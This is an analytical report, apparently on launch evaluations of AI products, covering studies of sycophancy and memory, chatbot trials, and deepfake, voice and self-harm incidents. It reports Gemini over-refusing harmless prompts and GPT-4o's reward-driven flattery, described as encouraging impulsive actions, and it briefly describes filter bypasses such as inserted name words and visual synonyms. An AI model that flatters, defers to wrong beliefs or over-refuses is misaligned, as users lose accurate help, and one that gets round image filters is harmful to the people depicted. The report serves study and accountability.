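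Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate how closely the model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model the chats as background made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could work out the student's politics, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied whether memory makes a model worse at correcting a user. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief and later asked a related question. They tested five models with three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any background.

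| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The increase was small for science and very large for moral questions. One possible reason is that a stored moral belief looks like a preference the model should respect, while a mistake about chemistry does not. The moral questions came from a set whose answers people largely agreed on, so deferring to the user still counted as an error in the test.

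The researchers attribute much of the problem to omissions in the memory systems, which may save the user's claim but not the assistant's correction of it. With Mem0, the rate of sycophancy on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken user (43.7%) or criticised them (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. With Zep, which seems to retain more of the assistant's side, the assistant's criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7% even without the user's admission.

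Accurate memories influenced models as false ones did, but improved their answers. When the user had been right and the model had originally been wrong, memory led the model to switch to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions. This fits the argument in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that deferring to a user is one case of a general tendency to adopt claims from the context. When the user and an apparently reliable source disagreed, models in that study sided with the source more often. If the argument is right, training a model to resist its users could also make it worse at accepting legitimate corrections.

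Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on their sycophancy questions. This figure and their 53% figure for irrelevant memories both come from deliberately difficult questions, so they are much higher than the failure rates to expect in ordinary use. The 97% result does show that such failures are easy to find, which is useful to a red team.

### Trials of memory with people

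A more flattering answer doesn't necessarily change its reader. Two large trials randomly assigned people to a chatbot with or without memory, and both found smaller effects on users than tests of the models might suggest.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. Giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The researchers also varied how much the model behaved like a friend by adjusting its internal activity directly. Friendlier versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about six points on a 100-point scale. People initially rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but the difference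 had fallen to four points by the twentieth session.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, and memory made no significant difference. Memory also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Participants could tell that the personalised chatbots knew about them, so a failure to notice the memory doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

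But with memory, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster from session to session, and people accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. The researchers treated these results as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues note that memory in the British trial made people more likely to see the model as a friend than as a tool, even though they didn't like it any better.

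The results on persuasion are mixed too. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality, and another in which personalisation had little effect on political opinions compared with factors such as model size. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tailoring replies to the user's context had no significant effect on emotional trust. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from a drop of about 0.6 to a rise of about 0.3.

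A flattering chatbot can affect people even if it has no memory. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, and a fourth group had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

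The effect is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to the smallest difference the OpenAI and MIT trial could reliably have detected. If memory makes a model more flattering, it could add to the effect, but testing this would require a trial that combines the two. The preference for flattery also means that a lab can't rely on user ratings to detect the problem.

The memory trials came long after the products they concern. OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. Jain and colleagues first published their results 19 months later, and the British trial appeared after 22 months. Akbulut and colleagues published theirs in September 2026, nearly two years after Google added memory to Gemini. The researchers built their own chatbots and recruited people to use them, so none of these designs needed users of a released product. A five-day trial like Google DeepMind's could fit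 into most launch schedules.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for company depend on the question asked. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 5% used one designed for companionship. For American teenagers, Kirk and colleagues cite a report of companion use as high as 70%, while Ibrahim and colleagues cite 12% for those who turn to chatbots for personal support. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia legislative document, cites a Pew survey that put overall chatbot use among American teenagers at 64%.

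OpenAI's survey received 4,076 replies. Among both heavy and ordinary users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but advanced voice mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used voice only there would not have seen it.

People may not report their own behaviour accurately either. In Google DeepMind's trial, participants with and without the memory feature gave similar questionnaire answers about how much they had disclosed, but a count of their messages suggested that disclosure was growing faster with memory.

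The hardest problem is working out what causes what. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was also related to a larger fall in socialising (−0.217), and it still predicted less socialising at the end after the researchers adjusted for how much people socialised at the start. That is some evidence that use comes first, but it can't rule out an event during the trial that affected both. The correlation is also weak, with time spent explaining about 5% of the variation between people.

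Other studies have found the opposite. In a one-week experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent more messages to a chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness. Like the heavy ChatGPT users, they chose how much to write, so neither result shows how more use would affect a given person. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had people text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen first-year student, or keep a short journal for two weeks. The chatbot didn't provide the same benefits as the student. A chatbot could therefore be better than having nobody to talk to and still leave someone worse off if it replaces a friend.

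Researchers could test whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more by varying the amount of use, which the OpenAI and MIT trial left to its participants. They could recruit heavy users who want to cut down, set a daily limit for a random half of them for a few months, and see whether that half became less lonely than the rest.

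## Incidents with image generators

Incidents after launch show what happens when thousands of people try to abuse a product at once, which a trial can't show because it compares averages. Image generators have been available the longest of the four categories, and some of the best-documented incidents involve them.

### How incident records work

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The editors normally leave out benchmark failures and general criticism of a product, and they record what sources allege without ruling on whether it's true.

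Editors of the AI Incident Database file each article or court document as a "report" and group reports about the same event into one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May 2026. Counting reports would mostly measure publicity. But counting incidents hides their size, because editors don't open a separate record for every image in a campaign, so a million abusive images can count as one incident, the same as a single embarrassing picture.

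The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it may mistake later ones for a separate event. A scandal that leads to months of lawsuits could therefore appear several times. The same page gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards found per day, about 10 and about 30, so the monitor's totals need to be treated with care.

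Both records depend on what journalists cover. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented. The people who built the early dataset searched Google and read promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the AI Incident Database. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that press attention shifts between subjects such as child safety and cyberattacks, so reports can fall simply because reporters have turned to another subject.

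Neither record includes the total number of images people generated, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. Companies have that number but choose when to publish it. Regulators can demand internal data, but their investigations are slow and they may not publish what they find.

Some victims never appear in any record. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew write in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that police have told victims of sexual deepfakes to simply "go offline". Victims who expect that answer have little reason to file a complaint, and others don't know the pictures exist. Harms spread thinly across society are also hard to record because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, they may be impossible to observe in any one person.

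### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, sexualised AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). The Verge reported that one post received more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. 404 Media, a technology news site, linked the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free tool that used DALL·E 3. Members got around its block on celebrities by inserting an extra word into a name, and avoided sexual words by describing objects and colours that would look like a sexual act.

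The second trick is a visual synonym, which OpenAI's red team had reported in 2022. By October 2023 OpenAI had also measured how often DALL·E 3 produced sexual images and public figures, but only in its own product. When Microsoft introduced Bing Image Creator, a closely related tool, in March 2023, it wrote that it would block prompts likely to produce harmful images, but gave no test results. A low failure rate in ChatGPT is weak evidence of how another company's product will perform with different filters, even if the underlying model is the same.

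Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters. It strengthened its text filters anyway, and 404 Media found that the group's methods stopped working. Microsoft's statement doesn't settle where the images came from, because a filter that misclassifies an explicit image as safe may leave no sign that it failed.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, then wrote to US senators and Washington state's attorney general. Jones said he had found a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards in December 2023 and had urged OpenAI to withdraw the model. OpenAI replied that the technique didn't bypass its safety systems, and outsiders had no way to check who was right.

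The 45 million views were for a single post. Nobody published a count of the images or of the other women the group targeted, most of whom could not have attracted the same attention.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024. In the announcement, Google described a watermark and safeguards to limit violent or sexual images and pictures of named people, but didn't mention historical accuracy. Within three weeks users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of American founding fathers who weren't white. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating people.

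The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, attributed the failure to two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

Google could have learned about the first fault from the DALL·E 3 card, published four months earlier, in which OpenAI warned that varying the people shown could go against what the user wanted. According to a report in an AI Incident Database entry, researchers had earlier noticed DALL·E 2 apparently adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts.

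OpenAI's warning named the problem but did not give history as an example, and OpenAI published its test of historical prompts only in 2025. Google did not mention the hazard at all. Even so, a few dozen prompts about historical groups would probably have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

The second fault would have been harder to catch before launch if the model changed afterwards, as Raghavan's account suggests. Google would have had to test the model on acceptable requests again after each update.

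Google didn't publish how many pictures were inaccurate. The inaccurate pictures caused offence and damaged trust in the product, but they didn't expose anyone's private life, and the press attention was out of proportion to the harm. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the responses unacceptable and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in late August 2024, with a new model and at first only for paying users. It still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals.

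### Sora 2 and people who had not agreed

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. Such videos raise the same concerns as still images, but they can also imitate a person's voice and movements. In the system card, OpenAI listed the use of someone's likeness without consent as a potential new risk.

OpenAI's stated restrictions at launch were fairly strict. It admitted users by invitation, barred video uploads, and restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people. It intended Sora to refuse requests for public figures and to show other real people only if they had opted in through "cameo", a feature that lets users control their own likeness. Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark.

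OpenAI tested its filters with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. OpenAI named other misuses of a likeness but gave no results for them, including putting real people in nonsexual, nonviolent videos without their consent.

The card does not specifically address people who have died. Within days of launch, users were making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, and Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending them to her. On 16 October OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request, acknowledging that some users had made disrespectful videos of him. It defended depicting historical figures as a matter of free speech, but accepted that families should ultimately control a person's likeness. It also let representatives of other public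 figures ask to opt out.

OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, so users could make these videos without defeating a filter, and a higher block rate would not have helped. The lab needed someone to ask who could consent on behalf of the dead, and a hazard analysis is a good way to raise that kind of question.

OpenAI's consent rule also failed for some living people. Videos imitated the voice and appearance of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

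OpenAI didn't publish a count of videos that misused a likeness. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, reported that the app had passed a million downloads in under five days. With that much demand, an invitation system can slow the growth of a problem but can't keep it small.

### Grok's edited photographs

The largest case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Grok has an X account that replies publicly to users. In late 2025, users could ask it to alter photographs of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok then posted the result, often where the person in the photograph could see it.

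By then xAI had earlier incidents to learn from. 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women down to their underwear in public replies. In August, according to TechSpot, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual content. A reporter at The Verge got a topless video of Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity.

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. However, the company doesn't appear to have published any safety tests of the editing feature. The hazard counts as omitted at launch, though the policy shows that xAI knew about it.

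EU law separately required X to look for such risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

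### How many images Grok made

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. For this New York Times analysis, they used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection manually.

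The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, gives a separate estimate based mostly on data from the days before the surge.

| Analysis | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
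| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluids | 65%, or about 3 million over 11 days |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no total |

With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point, which is too small to explain the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and may have defined "sexualised" differently.

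The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimated 23,338, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is four times CCDH's share, but it includes 18-year-olds and isn't limited to sexualised images.

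CCDH didn't examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show adults who had agreed, or people who don't exist. The detection company Copyleaks tried to count only nonconsensual images and found about one a minute on 31 December among the images it could observe, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it probably saw only a small part of Grok's output.

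Even the lower estimate of 1.8 million shows abuse on a huge scale, and all these counts leave out pictures made privately in Grok's own app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Outside researchers also have trouble studying X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research into such images.

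### X's response and the investigations

X initially held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred the account from showing real people in revealing clothing.

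Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. The restrictions also didn't remove images that were already online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that removed images could still be opened at their direct addresses. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

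Several countries blocked Grok, and regulators in many more began investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided three weeks later that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, so it could examine the network that displayed the pictures but not the lab that built the generator. Ofcom also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts, much as a red team would before launch.

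By mid-October, Ofcom's investigation of X had produced no finding on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom did find that some accounts with unverified ages could reach pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission's investigation of X was also undecided in early December.

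A court may be the first to rule on the lab's responsibility. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU also responded with a new rule in its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has covered AI systems that generate sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Providers can't offer a system in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

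Launch evaluations of image editors released in the EU now need to check whether the editor will undress people, since not knowing could be expensive for the lab. But the ban may not cover every image Grok made. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as covering realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, which might fall outside that definition. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that could settle this, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

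It's too early to judge enforcement, but the start was unimpressive. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it hadn't enforced the existing one against X. But the existing law requires large platforms to manage risks, while the ban applies directly to whoever supplies the generator.

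### Stable Diffusion and safeguards that users can remove

Microsoft and X could change their products within days because people used them through the companies' own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up that control. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2.

The model card released with Stable Diffusion listed impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. The developers also supplied a classifier to catch sexual images, but Casper and colleagues write that it didn't work very well and that users could switch it off. Stability AI planned to give the weights only to people who had registered and explained why they wanted them, but someone leaked the weights a few days before the release.

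With a tool called DreamBooth, users could also teach Stable Diffusion to draw a specific person from three to five pictures of them. People soon shared AI-generated pornography on Reddit, which closed several forums for breaking its rule on nonconsensual intimate images. By contrast, Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL·E 2 to produce particularly offensive content.

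An evaluation of a hosted product can reasonably include its filters, since users can't remove them. A determined user of an open model will switch the filter off, so evaluators have to test the model without it, then test it again after training it on the kind of pictures an abuser would use. If the results are bad, the developer can remove material from the training data or decide not to publish, but it can't recall copies once the model is out. Stability AI filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but people who preferred the earlier version could keep using it.

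Casper and colleagues also blame OpenAI, which had shown that such a generator was possible and published many details of its method. They found that OpenAI's risk document mentioned only in passing that DALL·E 2 might accelerate harmful uses of image generation, and didn't really discuss copycats. Their argument is weaker as a complaint about one company, because they accept that generators for offensive content were probably inevitable. But it does identify a gap in OpenAI's analysis, since OpenAI's filters couldn't stop abuse with someone else's model, however well they worked.

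### Did labs already know about these harms?

The cases only partly support the conclusion that labs had named most serious image harms by 2022 and that later incidents resulted from failed safeguards or poor release decisions.

| Case | Hazard | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer | Sexualised pictures of real people | Named by Microsoft; measured by OpenAI for its own product |
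| Gemini | Varied people where the prompt calls for particular ones | Omitted |
| Gemini | Refusal of harmless prompts | Omitted |
| Sora 2 | Living people shown without consent | Named; measured for sexual content |
| Sora 2 | Disrespectful videos of the dead | Omitted |
| Grok | Photographs edited into sexualised images | Omitted, though prohibited by xAI's policy |
| Stable Diffusion | Impersonation without consent | Named |

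Sexualised images are the clearest case of a risk that was known before companies launched photo editors in 2025. In its 2022 risk document for DALL·E 2, OpenAI treated harassment and exploitation of individuals as a main concern, especially when users edit part of an existing photograph, and gave changing a person's clothes as an example. Apps that undress women in photographs had existed since 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

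A hazard category can be so broad that almost any later incident seems to fit it. "Harassment" covers Grok's generation of images that undressed people, but it doesn't capture why the incident was so damaging. The generator was built into a social network and published its pictures as replies. Testing the same model in a private window could have measured how readily it produced such images, but not how quickly requests for them would spread once a celebrity joined in.

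The records are also biased in the claim's favour. Journalists recognise sexual deepfakes as news because people have worried about them for years. Slower harms, such as a loss of trust in photographs, may leave no single event for an editor to record. The cases therefore can't show how many harms the 2022 documents missed.

Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures came from a safeguard against stereotypes. It varied the people in pictures, as Google intended, but also did so where it shouldn't have. The safeguard would have scored well on a test of whether it made pictures more varied. Google also needed to test it on prompts where variety would be a mistake.

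## Incidents with voice modes, memory features and agents

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them publicly. Spoken conversations, flattering answers and an agent's clicks are usually visible only to the user and the company. Outsiders therefore learn about most incidents from people who complain or sue, or from the company, and all of them usually have an interest in how others see the incident.

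### The Sky voice

In September 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT five preset voices. One, Sky, belonged to a professional actress whose name the company kept private. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that's totally 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'*, most users didn't seem to notice any resemblance to Johansson, who had voiced a virtual assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. That changed in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a livelier version of Sky. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once named *Her* as a favourite science fiction film, and he posted the single word "her" that week (Fortune, 2024).

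OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a timeline. The company's casting agency put out a call in May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions, and the chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July. On 11 September, Altman asked Johansson to become a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. He asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. Johansson then hired lawyers, who wrote to ask how the company had come up with Sky, according to Fortune's report on her response. OpenAI paused the voice on 19 May.

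The evidence favours OpenAI on the narrow question of whether it copied Johansson. The Washington Post reviewed casting documents and recordings for an article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. In brief recordings of the Sky actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her*. But OpenAI had asked for Johansson's voice twice and its chief executive had invited the comparison, so people could reasonably object to the result even if nobody had set out to imitate her.

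Testing the model would not have revealed this problem, which came from decisions about casting, delivery and publicity. OpenAI's later classifier checks whether GPT-4o's speech matches the chosen preset voice, and Sky would have passed because it was the preset. OpenAI could have played each voice to a few hundred people and asked whether it reminded them of anyone. Even that might have missed the resemblance in 2023, when few users remarked on it. The company needed to repeat the check with the new delivery and to involve someone who knew that Johansson had already turned OpenAI down.

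OpenAI had considered a similar hazard two months earlier, when it proposed the no-go list for voices that customers might create with Voice Engine. The casting criteria it published for its own preset voices included warmth, charisma and a voice that "inspires trust", but no check for resemblance to someone famous.

### Cloned voices and voice assistants

Known fraud and deception with cloned voices has mostly involved dedicated cloning tools. The robocalls that imitated President Biden in January 2024, for example, used audio from a commercial cloning service. A voice assistant with a few preset voices is poorly suited to this kind of fraud, because someone posing as a victim's daughter needs to copy her voice and control the words.

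Voice-cloning fraud needs different safeguards from disputes like the one over Sky. The lab chose the Sky voice and could have prevented the problem by choosing another, but in cloning fraud the attacker chooses the voice. A lab that blocks cloning in its own product may only send the attacker to a competitor.

Public reports tie few specific harms to an assistant's own voice mode. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices is best described as a near miss, because OpenAI found it in testing and built a safeguard. OpenAI hasn't published how often that safeguard has cut off a conversation, and a user who hears a second or two of their own voice may restart the app rather than report it.

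The shortage of reports is only weak evidence that voice modes are safe. Some scams don't need a cloned voice. Microsoft's red team built its automated scammer from a text model and ordinary speech software, and a caller posing as a bank employee can use any pleasant voice. The victim couldn't tell which product produced the speech, so an incident record would probably list the call as phone fraud without naming a lab.

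### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

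OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. To train an update, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings can reward flattery. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

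OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
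| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt to use | Some found its behaviour slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Not part of the launch process | None |

Some expert testers were worried about a change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery, which turned out to be the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though the other test results looked good. It released the update because trial users liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

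The trial involved real users, but it measured whether they liked the replies. That measure can't detect flattery, because many people enjoy it, as Ibrahim and colleagues later found. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but the company hadn't made this work part of its launch process. It has since added tests for flattery. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise about announcements, but they can't easily check the promise to block launches, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace.

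OpenAI treated memory as only a minor factor in the failure. The update included changes to make better use of memory, which OpenAI thought might have contributed in combination with the other changes. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments by Jain and colleagues had mixed results, which are consistent with this cautious account.

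ChatGPT had begun drawing on users' past conversations on 10 April, two weeks before the update, so some people got a more extensive memory and a more agreeable model in the same month. The post-mortem doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so there isn't enough evidence to call the episode a failure of the memory feature.

On the scale of measured, named and omitted, flattery counts as omitted because no launch document warned users about it, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI publishes system cards for what it considers big launches, and it had expected this update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance.

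### Lawsuits over self-harm and delusions

OpenAI acknowledged in the post-mortem that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. Many lawsuits now concern such conversations.

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Later accounts list 12. One case concerns the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and another concerns a murder-suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight of the cases, five of them wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48. The post includes a warning that the motion is a partisan document.

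The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI designed several features to create psychological dependence, including a persistent memory that stored intimate details about the teenager. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

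*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes another 13 complaints that lawyers and state officials filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite some models' flattery and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims at the same time.

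The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four of the five private suits. The group's announcement, Tech Justice Law (2026), describes three of them. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over three months convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, the plaintiffs say that months of conversations led them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The group blames the chatbot's design but doesn't single out memory or voice.

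The court's main finding so far, reported in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, is that the coordinated cases share questions of law and fact. This procedural finding is a reason to handle the cases together, but it does not address whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. In mid-October, Bernard and Hendrix reported new filings but no ruling on what caused the deaths or delusions.

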